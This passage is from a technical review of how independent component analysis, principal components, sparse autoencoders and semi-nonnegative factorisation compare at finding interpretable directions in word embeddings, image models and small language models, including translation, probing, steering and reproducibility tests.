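|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 300 (all) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last row is identical for ICA and PCA because the test uses only dot products, which rotation preserves. With ten components, ICA kept about two-thirds of the full performance and PCA about a quarter.

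ICA's advantage over PCA varied by subject. With ten components, ICA scored 0.90 on the capitals of common countries, compared with 0.37 for PCA. On turning adjectives into adverbs, ICA scored 0.02 and PCA 0.01, but even the full embeddings scored only 0.13. Varimax scored slightly higher than ICA on currencies, at 0.30 compared with 0.28.

The pattern was similar when the researchers compared the embeddings with people's ratings of how similar two words are. On WS353, one of the six sets of ratings, ICA with ten components had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.32 for PCA. On SimLex-999, which is designed to separate similarity from association, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.13. ICA's largest components seem to capture a word's topic better than its finer shades of meaning.

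These tests measure how much information a few components hold, but people may not be able to interpret a compact code. The tests complement the intruder tests because they cover each word's largest components, not just the highest-scoring words on each axis.

### Matching axes across seven languages

A rotation that reflected quirks of one dataset would be unlikely to give the same axes for another. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore ran ICA separately on fastText embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages: English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each language's embeddings were learned only from text in that language.

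They then used bilingual dictionaries to match the axes. For English and Spanish, they used 11,965 pairs of translated words to calculate the correlation between every English axis and every Spanish axis. They paired the two axes with the highest correlation, then repeated this with the remaining axes, which changed only the order of the axes.

The ICA axes matched well across the languages, and the five strongest matches concerned first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. The corresponding PCA axes correlated more weakly with their partners and more strongly with axes they should not have matched. Choosing the best of many correlations always produces some apparent agreement, for PCA as much as for ICA.

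A search for non-Gaussian directions can find false ones when there are too few data points for the number of dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this unlikely in their case because they had 50,000 words for 300 dimensions. Excess kurtosis was positive on every ICA axis in every language. Its median ranged from 12 in Chinese to 30 in English, and the team could not tell whether such differences came from the languages or from the training of the embeddings.

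The plots of matching axes show only the best 100 of the 300, so they do not establish that every component has a counterpart in other languages. Shared axes might also reflect similar subject matter in the texts, but PCA axes derived from the same texts agreed much less. The result is good evidence that ICA recovers some structure that the embeddings share. It is weaker evidence on whether people would recognise that structure, and the labels for the axes came from reading their top words.

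### Translation as a test of the match

If matched axes mean the same thing, a word and its translation should have similar coordinates. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by translating from English into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. For each English word, they found the nearest vector in the other language and checked whether it belonged to a correct translation.

The researchers compared ICA and PCA with least squares and Procrustes, two supervised methods that learn a map between the languages from translated pairs. Least squares can use any linear map, while Procrustes can use only a rotation or reflection. The researchers repeated the test after rotating and stretching each language's embeddings with a different random linear transformation. They also tried a second set of embeddings, MUSE, whose creators had already aligned the languages. The table gives average accuracy.

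| Method | Standard fastText | Standard, transformed | MUSE | MUSE, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7% | 55.3% | 78.9% | 51.4% |
| Procrustes | 85.0% | 18.7% | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

On the standard embeddings, ICA's accuracy was less than a quarter of the supervised baselines', so it is hard to accept for those embeddings Yamagiwa and colleagues' claim that ICA "performed comparably to the supervised baselines". ICA matched or beat Procrustes after the random transformations, but those transformations stretch the space, which Procrustes can't undo. Least squares can, and it scored higher than ICA in all four columns.

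The ICA translation was not fully unsupervised either. ICA was run on each language separately, but matching the axes between languages required the dictionaries, according to an appendix to the paper.

ICA still found about 20 times as many correct translations as PCA on the standard embeddings. Both methods used the same dictionaries, and only to reorder their axes, whereas least squares could adjust all 90,000 entries of a 300-by-300 matrix.

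The random transformations hardly affected ICA because whitening removes any invertible linear transformation except for a rotation, and ICA then estimates the rotation from the data. Such transformations can change the results of PCA because stretching the space changes which directions have the most variance. Even without stretching, principal components with similar variances can mix differently in two languages.

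ICA's accuracy stayed at 43.3% after the random transformations destroyed the alignment between MUSE's languages. This also casts doubt on Yamagiwa and colleagues' explanation that ICA probably did better on MUSE because its languages were already aligned. The two collections may differ in some other way, such as the text used to train them.

### BERT and image models

Static embeddings are tables, so matching them does not show that ICA works on activations. Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran English BERT on news sentences and collected 100,000 activations of 768 numbers each. They matched BERT's ICA axes with those of English fastText by pairing each activation with the fastText vector for the same word. The best-matched axes included ones for first names, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. PCA axes again matched less well.

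The values on BERT's axes also depended on context. Two occurrences of "shore" that referred to land beside the sea had large values on the axis for ships and the sea. A third, in the phrase "shore up", had a value near zero. A static embedding could not distinguish these uses, because it has only one vector for "shore".

For images, the researchers used five models with different designs: ViT-Base, ResMLP-12, Swin-S, ResNet-18 and RegNetY-200MF. They ran 100,000 photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes through each model and took the activations just before the final layer. Because every model processed the same photographs, the researchers could correlate axes between models directly. They then linked the image axes to English fastText through the words in the class names.

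One ViT-Base axis responded to bottles and beer. The matching axes in ResMLP-12, Swin-S and RegNetY-200MF also had larger values for pictures of alcoholic drinks, and the words on the matching fastText axis included "beer", "bottle" and "wine". The researchers described the ICA match between ViT-Base and ResMLP-12 as very good and found the PCA match less clear.

The strength of the correlations between matched axes is a better guide to how well two models agree than the number of matches, because the procedure pairs axes even when their correlation is weak. It found partners in all four other models for 292 PCA axes and 276 ICA axes of ViT-Base, but the higher count for PCA is weak evidence that its axes agree better across models.

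Training may have built some human categories into these activations. This version of ViT-Base learned to match images with text, so its agreement with word embeddings is not very surprising. The other four models are standard ImageNet classifiers, and the layer before a classifier's output has to make its classes easy to separate. So the experiment doesn't show that ICA would find human categories in an image model trained without labels or captions. The difference between ICA and PCA is still informative, because both methods received the same activations.

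### Normalised components and small language models

A word can have a high value on an axis just because its whole vector is long. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) deals with this by scaling every word's vector to length 1 after ICA. For example, a word with a value of 10 on an axis and a vector of length 40 falls to 0.25, while a word with a value of 8 and a vector of length 10 falls to 0.8. The second word then ranks higher, which is reasonable because a larger share of its vector lies along that axis.

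On GloVe, another set of static word embeddings, ICA beat PCA in an automatic intruder test both with and without this scaling. The scaling improved both methods' scores, so some of PCA's poor scores in other tests may come from how researchers picked the top words.

The paper uses "ultraviolet" and "light" to show what the rotation changes. Their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of their normalised vectors, is 0.485 in both the ICA and the PCA coordinates. With ICA, "ultraviolet" has a value of 0.535 on an axis related to the spectrum, and "light" has 0.554. Their product is 0.296, so this axis accounts for about 61% of the similarity. With PCA, the same total is spread over many small products, and no axis shows why the words are similar. "Light" also has a fairly large value on an axis for boxing, presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight.

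Most of the other ICA values are small but not zero. In 300 dimensions, a normalised component typically has a magnitude of around 0.06, and a histogram of components from many words closely fits a Gaussian curve. So these vectors, unlike the codes of a sparse autoencoder, are sparse only in that a few values are much larger than the rest.

In the same 2024 paper, Yamagiwa and colleagues matched GloVe's axes with axes from the activations of four language models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. They ran ICA separately on 50,000 activations from each model and found over 100 axes with similar meanings in GloVe and all four models. PCA gave no such shared axes. They caution that people assigned the meanings by reading each axis's top words, and that some axes could not be interpreted this way. The models are also much smaller than those in use in 2026, with Pythia-160M having only 160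 million parameters.

### Ordering and grouping the components

Keeping only the first few principal components gives a smaller representation, but ICA components have no built-in order. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024), in *Axis Tour*, arranged ICA axes so that neighbours have similar meanings. They represented each axis by the average of its top 100 normalised word vectors and looked for the round trip through all 300 axes that maximised the total similarity between neighbours. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

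On GloVe, neighbouring axes in the tour had an average cosine similarity of 0.244, compared with 0.017 for axes sorted by skewness. One stretch of the tour went from the Balkans through Russia, central Europe, Germany and France to Canada and Australia, then on to English towns and football leagues. Another included separate axes for courts, lawsuits and criminal charges.

A person might group those last three axes under "law". Some human categories may therefore correspond to a group of ICA components, and a test that looks for the single best component would miss them. The researchers also used the tour to make smaller embeddings by merging neighbouring axes. For most sizes, these did as well as or better than PCA and ordinary ICA on analogies, word similarity and sorting words into categories. The grouping is imperfect because a one-dimensional route can place two related axes far apart.

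## Principal components, independent components and sparse dictionaries compared on language models

Researchers who compare PCA and ICA on language models usually also test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). ICA scored higher than PCA in each of the three studies below that tested both. SAEs beat ICA in the first two, but Liu and Han argue that earlier researchers underrated ICA because they fitted it badly.

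### SAEs against four baselines on Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in 2023. They used the automated interpretability score to compare SAE features from Pythia-70M's residual stream with neurons, random directions, principal components and independent components, taking 150 features from each method. The SAEs had 1,024 features each, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

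SAE features scored far higher than the four alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. They scored about the same as ICA, the best alternative, in layer 4 and barely higher than the alternatives in layer 5, the last layer. Neurons did no better than random directions, as one would expect if the axes of the residual stream have no special status.

The shrinking lead may mean that either SAEs or the score works less well in late layers. Late features can be more complex, and many are easiest to describe by their effect on the model's next-word prediction, which GPT-4 was not given when it wrote its descriptions. For example, one feature in the last layer was active on text inside parentheses and made the model predict a closing parenthesis.

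SAE features have a built-in advantage over components because their thresholds keep them inactive unless their input is high, whereas a principal component counts as active on half of the activation space. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this explained the SAEs' lead by allowing only K of the PCA or ICA components to be active for each activation, with K equal to the average number of active features in that layer's SAE. The advantage accounted for at most a small part of the lead.

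SAEs with fewer features than activation dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so their lead over ICA also did not depend on having more features than ICA can return.

A poor fit is harder to rule out for ICA than for PCA. Cunningham and colleagues fit PCA on as much data as the SAEs, but they ran ICA on only about 4 million activations because it converged so slowly.

### Changing a model's behaviour with a few features

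In a second experiment, Cunningham and colleagues tested how many features they had to change to alter a specific behaviour of Pythia-410M. They gave the model sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They also ran it on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the features, and copied some of their values into the original run to try to make the model's predictions match those for the Vanessa version.

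In layer 11, SAE features needed fewer and smaller changes than principal components to bring the predictions equally close to the target. The researchers did not test ICA.

As a control that bears directly on higher-order information, the researchers trained the same kind of network without the L1 penalty, so that it minimised only the squared reconstruction error. This network lacked the SAEs' advantage over PCA, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity and not from using an autoencoder.

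However, sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so the predictions remained further from the target even after many changes. In Pythia-70M, replacing the layer 2 activations with an SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. PCA and ICA reconstruct activations exactly if they keep every component.

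As with the compact word embeddings, features that concentrate a behaviour are not necessarily ones that people would recognise.

### Fitting ICA to language-model activations

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han argue that standard ICA software is unreliable on language-model activations. They give Cunningham and colleagues' baseline as an example, since it used the FastICA implementation in scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library, without adapting it. They moved the algorithm to graphics processors and made three changes:

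1. **Row normalisation.** They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening. A few tokens have extremely long activations, which can dominate the fit. If one activation in 10,000 were 100 times as long as the others, it would contribute as much to the covariance matrix as all the others together.
2. **A tolerant stopping rule.** FastICA normally counts as converged only when every component has almost stopped moving between iterations. If this does not happen within the iteration limit, Liu and Han accept the layer when 95% of the components have settled, and they flag the rest as unstable. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, up to 38 components could still be moving.
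3. **Fewer components for hard layers.** If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

Row normalisation discards the length of each activation. It also departs slightly from the linear mixing model, because it divides all the sources in an activation by the same number, which differs between activations.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with the first two changes.

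| Activations used | Raw, strict rule | Raw, tolerant rule | Normalised, strict rule | Normalised, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

With a million activations, the number of accepted layers rose from 2 to 10, and total iterations fell by 21.5%. Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. The tolerant rule added two accepted layers only by relaxing the definition of success.

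The improvement is largest in the last row. With 100,000 activations, the standard method already succeeded on seven layers, normalisation didn't change the number accepted, and the tolerant rule added two. Liu and Han don't explain why the raw fits did so much better here than with ten times as much data.

ICA can also converge without finding real structure. Nine layers passed the convergence test with 1,000 normalised activations, barely more than the number of dimensions. With so little data, ICA can easily find directions that look non-Gaussian by chance.

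The third change seems to have mattered most for Gemma 2 2B. Liu and Han later drew a random sample of components that included 47 from this model's residual stream, all with index numbers below 900. Such a sample would be extremely unlikely if the layers had kept all 2,304 components, so most layers probably passed only after at least one halving.

Liu and Han make a good case that Cunningham and colleagues' ICA baseline was weak, but they did not refit ICA to Pythia-70M or use the same automated score, so we can't tell how much of the SAEs' lead would remain with a stronger baseline. When Yamagiwa and colleagues stopped ICA early on word embeddings, it scored lower on the intruder test but still well above PCA.

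### Which directions are the least Gaussian

In their kurtosis comparison, Liu and Han found that ICA directions were the least Gaussian, followed by directions from public SAEs and then random ones. On their project page, they write a little more cautiously that ICA directions "typically exceed" SAE directions.

The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage. For ICA, Liu and Han projected the activations onto the reading vectors, but for SAEs they used the decoder directions, which are writing vectors. Projecting onto a writing vector usually mixes in other sources, which lowers kurtosis.

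The SAE's codes are much more heavy-tailed than these projections because the encoder sets most of them to zero. A feature that was active as rarely as the average one in O'Neill and colleagues' SAE for GPT-2 Small, and always at the same strength, would have an excess kurtosis of about 460, compared with 298 for the "after" component, the most heavy-tailed in Liu and Han's sample. The ordering therefore applies to directions in activation space and would probably be different for the codes.

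### Labelling 150 random components

Liu and Han also tested whether annotators could label 50 randomly chosen components from each of three models, using the procedure of top examples and contrasting prompts described earlier. The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident about 127.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
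| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The paper describes the annotators only as experts. The sample included only components that had converged, so the unstable ones did not count against ICA. The annotators labelled each component only at the end with the strongest example, so a high-confidence label may leave the other end unexplained.

These success rates are high, but without the same audit of PCA components, SAE features or random directions, it is unclear how much ICA contributed to them. Someone who can revise a label until it passes a test might also find passing labels for many of these alternatives.

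Most of the labels describe narrow patterns in text. The annotators classed 54 components as responding to particular words, 33 to short phrases and 11 to surface forms such as words beginning with a certain letter. The labels "Letter Z", "]" and "two leading whitespaces" name recognisable categories but reveal little about what the model has learned.

Other components had broader meanings, including Turkish text, immigration policy and cryptography. One component in GPT-2 Small responded to the language of video games. Its value was 21.5 on a sentence advising players not to fight "before dragon" unless a teammate was ready. The value fell to 0.2 when the annotator kept the sentence structure but changed the advice to not leaving before dinner unless everyone had arrived.

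Liu and Han do not report whether non-Gaussian components are easier to label, but their full list of components can also be used to test this. The table below counts the components by excess kurtosis and confidence.

| Excess kurtosis | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 or above | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Annotators were highly confident about 90% of the components with excess kurtosis of 2 or more, but about only one of the ten components below 2. This is some of the most direct evidence that non-Gaussian directions in language models are easier for people to name. However, ten components is a small sample. The annotators also relied mainly on the strongest examples, so the possible bias towards heavy-tailed features applies here too. In addition, the software displayed each component's kurtosis, which could have affected the annotators'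 confidence.

If near-Gaussian directions are usually this hard to label, random directions would also be hard to label in the same audit. The result for PCA is harder to predict because Liu and Han did not measure the kurtosis of principal components.

### How components combine for one word

Even components with clear labels may not match the categories a person would choose for a given word. Liu and Han examined the word "bank" in a paragraph that used it twice for a financial institution and twice for a river's edge. In GPT-2 Small's token embeddings, the four occurrences were identical, and the strongest component had the label "Bank, Mortgage". In later layers, the occurrences separated according to the preceding text.

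When the paragraph described Maya sitting on the grassy bank, the strongest components included ones for water, places, crouching or sitting, and body movement. ICA represented this single sense of "bank" as a combination of several more general concepts, and no component stood for "riverbank".

The last "bank" also meant a riverbank, but its strongest components included finance and investment. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the preceding words were about counters, accounts and vaults, and the model had not yet processed the phrase "of earth holding the river in place", which came after "bank".

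ICA splits the embeddings of familiar word pairs in a similar way. In Qwen's token embeddings, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has strong components for women and for the letter Q. "King" has a strong component for the letter K, but none of its strongest components is for men. ICA therefore shows differences in spelling as well as gender, and gender is prominent only for "queen", whereas popular accounts of word embeddings describe the difference between the words as gender.

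These examples come from components that Liu and Han had already labelled, and the labels depend on human judgement. They show that a few components can give a readable description of an activation, but not how often this happens.

### Sparse probing with PCA, ICA and SAEs

Sparse probing allows a direct comparison between ICA and PCA, which the audit did not make. Earlier evaluations with SAEBench included PCA but, according to Liu and Han, did not systematically test ICA. Liu and Han added ICA, along with ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training.

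The comparison covered eight datasets and two layers of each model (layers 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, and layers 12 and 20 of the other two). ICA was more accurate than PCA and ITDA in all three models and competitive with the public SAEs.

Larger dictionaries may have given the SAEs an advantage. The Gemma 2 2B SAE had about 16,000 features, compared with at most 4,608 for ICA, counting the positive and negative halves of each component separately. Each Gemma SAE was also trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, at least 4,000 times the million activations that Liu and Han used for each layer.

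Liu and Han also tried smaller SAEs, to see whether dictionary size hurt SAEs' performance when the test allowed only a few features. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the first groups of features from Matryoshka SAEs did worse than ICA, so a small dictionary alone does not explain ICA's results, at least in that layer.

The scale of the components might explain ICA's lead over PCA, though dictionary size cannot. SAEBench ranks features by how much their average values differ between texts in a category and other texts. ICA components all have variance 1, while principal components usually keep their original variances. If the ranking uses the plain difference in averages, a principal component with a standard deviation of 10 and a difference of 1 would rank above one with a standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 0.5, although the second separates the two groups of texts much better.

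Row normalisation may also have helped ICA. Liu and Han describe it as part of their ICA procedure and don't mention applying it to PCA. In their study of word embeddings, Yamagiwa and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing different rotations of the same whitened data. The same control on language-model activations would show how much of ICA's lead comes from higher-order information.

Liu and Han compared ICA only with SAEs on targeted probe perturbation. ICA led when they removed a small or medium number of features, but its lead shrank, and sometimes reversed, when they removed more. This is partly because ICA has a smaller dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, removing 500 one-sided features takes away about a third of ICA's total but under 2% of the SAE's. Chanin found problems with this test, so the result adds little to the case for ICA.

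All three models have about 2 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by 2026 standards. Liu and Han's project page gives instructions for fitting one layer of Qwen3.6-27B but no test results for it. Larger models may represent more features that depend on context, and ICA's components for such features tended to be less heavy-tailed. It is therefore unclear whether ICA would remain competitive at that scale.

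### Whether ICA and SAEs find the same directions

If two methods with different objectives find the same direction, that direction is less likely to be an artifact of either method. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity to the component's writing vector. They give examples from the 50 audited components in each model.

| Model | Lowest match | Median | Highest | Expected by chance |
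|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.095 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 | about 0.10 |

The last column is an estimate that does not come from the paper. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest absolute value among N such similarities behaves roughly like the largest of 2N draws from a Gaussian, so it is about

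√(2 ln(2N)/d).

This gives 0.17 for GPT-2 Small, which has about 32,000 SAE directions in 768 dimensions, and 0.095 for Gemma, which has about 16,000 in 2,304 dimensions.

The weakest matches are no better than chance, but the median matches are about two and a half times the chance level in GPT-2 Small and four and a half times in Gemma. A similarity of 0.44 is still modest, because it means that the two directions share about 19% of their squared length (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

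The estimate assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, which makes the chance level too low. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and ICA and SAEs both find directions in which the activations vary substantially. If all the ICA and SAE directions for GPT-2 Small lay in the same 115 of its 768 dimensions, the formula would give a chance level of 0.44, the same as the observed median. A better baseline would use random directions with the same covariance as the activations, or the matches between SAE directions and principal components.

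Liu and Han also checked whether the matching SAE feature was active on the strongest example of each of the nine components in the table. The three features with the weakest matches were inactive, and the other six were active. An SAE activates only a small fraction of its features on any token, so the activity of these six is unlikely to be a coincidence. For the "after" component, whose similarity was 0.44, the matching feature was the most active SAE feature on that token. A component and an SAE feature may therefore respond to the same thing even when their directions are not very close.

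This comparison shows how many ICA components resemble some SAE feature, but not how many SAE features ICA has found. GPT-2 Small's SAE has more than 40 times as many features as ICA can return components, so most of its features cannot have a separate matching component.

The two kinds of feature also activated differently along a sentence. In one about depositing a cheque, several ICA components stayed active across related words such as "bank", "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas SAE features mostly peaked at a single word or a short span. A person might call the first pattern "a passage about banking" and the second "the word 'deposit'", which are both human categories but differ in level of detail. Liu and Han showed this for only one sentence, though they ran it through all three models.

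### Factual knowledge in Gemma 2

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with PCA, ICA and random directions on larger models, the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences to complete, such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", and decomposed the activations of the MLP layers, which process each token separately and apply a nonlinear function to each neuron.

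They scored each method by how far the probability of the correct answer fell when they set the most active features to zero and rebuilt the activation. They also used a version of the automated interpretability score in which GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of a feature from three examples and then predicted the feature's value on six more.

SAEs did best on both measures, and ICA was the strongest alternative. In the 9-billion-parameter model, SAE features scored about 0.64 for interpretability, roughly twice ICA's score. Removing these features lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 78%, roughly 1.3 times the drop for ICA.

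The table shows the SAEs' lead as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. Values above 0.8 count as large by convention.

| Measure and model | SAE lead over PCA | SAE lead over ICA | SAE lead over random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability, 2B | 0.70 | 0.38 | 2.94 |
| Drop in probability, 9B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 3.81 |
| Interpretability, 2B | 1.29 | 0.71 | 1.64 |
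| Interpretability, 9B | 1.27 | 0.85 | 2.09 |

The first measure is biased towards SAEs. Chen and colleagues compare the probability from the original activation with the probability from a rebuilt activation that lacks the chosen features, so any rebuilding error can increase the apparent effect of removing those features. SAEs always leave some error, while a full set of ICA components rebuilds the activation exactly. Comparing against a rebuilt activation with all features kept would correct for this.

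The ICA baseline is also doubtful. According to the appendix, it used FastICA with four times as many components as dimensions, but standard FastICA cannot return more components than dimensions. It also used a cubic function, which corresponds to kurtosis and is more sensitive to extreme values than the usual log-cosh. This choice may have considerably worsened ICA's results, since Liu and Han found that extreme activations could disrupt even the log-cosh version.

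The description of the SAEs is inconsistent too. Chen and colleagues state in the main text that they used ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, which have a JumpReLU activation, but in the appendix they list training settings for SAEs with a sigmoid activation. Until this is resolved, the study is stronger evidence that ICA outperforms PCA than of how far SAEs outperform ICA. Even the comparison between ICA and PCA needs some caution, because the PCA baseline kept only enough components to explain 95% of the variance, so the two baselines had different numbers of features.

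### Factorising MLP activations without an autoencoder

Higher-order structure can also come from rules about which numbers may be negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, used a method of this kind, known as SNMF. They put the activations of many tokens into the columns of a matrix A and approximated it as

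A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature's direction, and each column of Y holds the features' nonnegative strengths for one token. The entries of Z can be negative.

Without that rule, minimising the squared error would not determine the directions, because replacing Z with ZM and Y with M⁻¹Y gives the same approximation for any invertible matrix M. Whitening data leaves a narrower ambiguity, in which only a rotation is undetermined. Requiring the strengths to be nonnegative excludes many of these alternatives, but not all.

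Shafran and colleagues also made each direction sparse by keeping only its largest weights and setting the others to zero. Each feature therefore uses few neurons, whereas sparsity in an SAE means that each token uses few features. Limiting the number of neurons makes sense in an MLP layer, where individual neurons have a special status that the axes of the residual stream lack.

The researchers tested 100 to 400 features per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, and the researchers then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the features found by semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. On this test, SNMF did about as well as public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or better, and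 it outperformed SAEs of the same size that the researchers trained on the same data. They caution that small SAEs were hard to train and might improve with more tuning.

SNMF did even better at steering, which means adding a feature to a model's activations to change the text it writes. Shafran and colleagues started each text with "I think that", steered the model with one feature at various strengths, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the result for fluency and for how well it expressed the feature's description. SNMF beat SAEs in every layer they tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept.

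The steering test is less demanding than it may appear. For later layers, the researchers based each feature's description on the words that its direction made more or less likely, so adding that direction should produce related text. They also kept only each feature's best result across 14 combinations of strength and sign. Both choices applied to SAEs too, so they don't by themselves explain SNMF's lead, but they make the scores a poor guide to how reliably any one feature steers the model's output.

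In a further experiment, the features for the seven days of the week shared some neurons, and each also had some of its own. In GPT-2 Large, increasing the activity of the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Increasing the activity of the neurons specific to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six days. The category "day of the week" and the narrower category "Monday" were therefore both present, each as a group of neurons rather than a single one.

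The main comparisons in the study did not include PCA or ICA, so they cannot show whether SNMF's advantage comes from using higher-order information. They show that methods other than SAEs can also find recognisable features in language models. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features at a time, and a method that does well with a few broad features might not do as well with thousands of narrow ones.

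## Whether a second fit finds the same features

FastICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from random numbers, so two fits to the same activations can return different features. If a method recovers the sources, a second fit should find them again. Researchers can check this without labels or human judges.

Passing the check is weak evidence by itself. PCA has no random start, so it returns the same components every time, even when they are mixtures of the sources. Failing the check is also ambiguous, because if a network has more sources than a dictionary has room for, two runs could find different sets of real sources. And a feature that returns in every run may still mean nothing to people, as may a correctly recovered source.

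### Matching the features of two runs

The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers have to match the features of one run to those of the other. They measure how similar two features are by correlating their values over the same data or by taking the cosine similarity of their directions, ignoring the sign for ICA.

The simplest rule pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other run, but several features can then share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice may matter little in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules on SAEs and got nearly identical sets of matched features.

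The algorithm gives every feature a partner, however poor, so researchers also need a threshold for what counts as a match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a poorly matched pair from two SAEs trained on different amounts of data. One feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

SAE studies commonly count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Unrelated directions almost never reach this in a space with hundreds of dimensions. However, an equal mixture of two perpendicular sources has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for both.

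### Repeated runs of ICA

Musil and Mareček ran ICA twice on the same word embeddings. They report that a "large proportion" of the components in one run correlated strongly with exactly one component in the other, but they give no figure. The word "exactly" is less informative than it seems, because when two runs keep all the dimensions, the squared correlations between one component and all the components of the other run add up to 1, so no component can have a correlation above 0.71 with two of them.

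Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, give numbers. They used 300-dimensional fastText embeddings of 50,000 words in each of English, Japanese and Chinese, and ran ICA ten times per language. They then applied Icasso, a procedure that Himberg and colleagues developed in 2004 for brain recordings:

1. Calculate the absolute correlation between components from different runs.
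2. Treat each of the 3,000 components as its own cluster, and repeatedly merge the two most similar clusters until 300 remain.
3. Score each cluster by the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components.

A component that reappears almost unchanged in every run gives a cluster with a score near 1. Scores dropped clearly below 0.8, so Li and colleagues used 0.8 as the cutoff. This left 118 clusters in English (39%), 104 in Chinese (35%) and 64 in Japanese (21%).

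By this standard, most ICA components of word embeddings are not reliably repeatable. The true share of repeatable components could be even lower, because the formula includes each component's similarity to itself. A component that appeared in only one run and formed a cluster alone would therefore score close to 1, and Li and colleagues do not give the cluster sizes. But 0.8 is a strict cutoff for an average over many pairs, so some components below it may have returned in most runs.

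The researchers also looked for matches between languages, using 118 components from each, although only 64 of the Japanese clusters had passed the cutoff. They found 47 groups of matching components, 26 of which included all three languages. Five people who knew the languages judged whether the matched components shared a meaning. The reported kappa of 0.36 measures agreement among the judges, not how often they accepted a match.

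These results are for static word embeddings. Li and colleagues also tried BERT, but ICA did not converge, which they attribute mainly to a lack of data. Liu and Han's stability flags for larger language models each come from a single fit, so they do not measure agreement between runs.

### SAEs trained from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

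The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. The features fell into two groups, those with close matches and those whose partners were largely unrelated. With seven more SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%.

Features that appeared in more runs had better automated interpretability scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run were also easy to describe. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on a detection test, although its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A single SAE can therefore miss recognisable categories that another run would have found.

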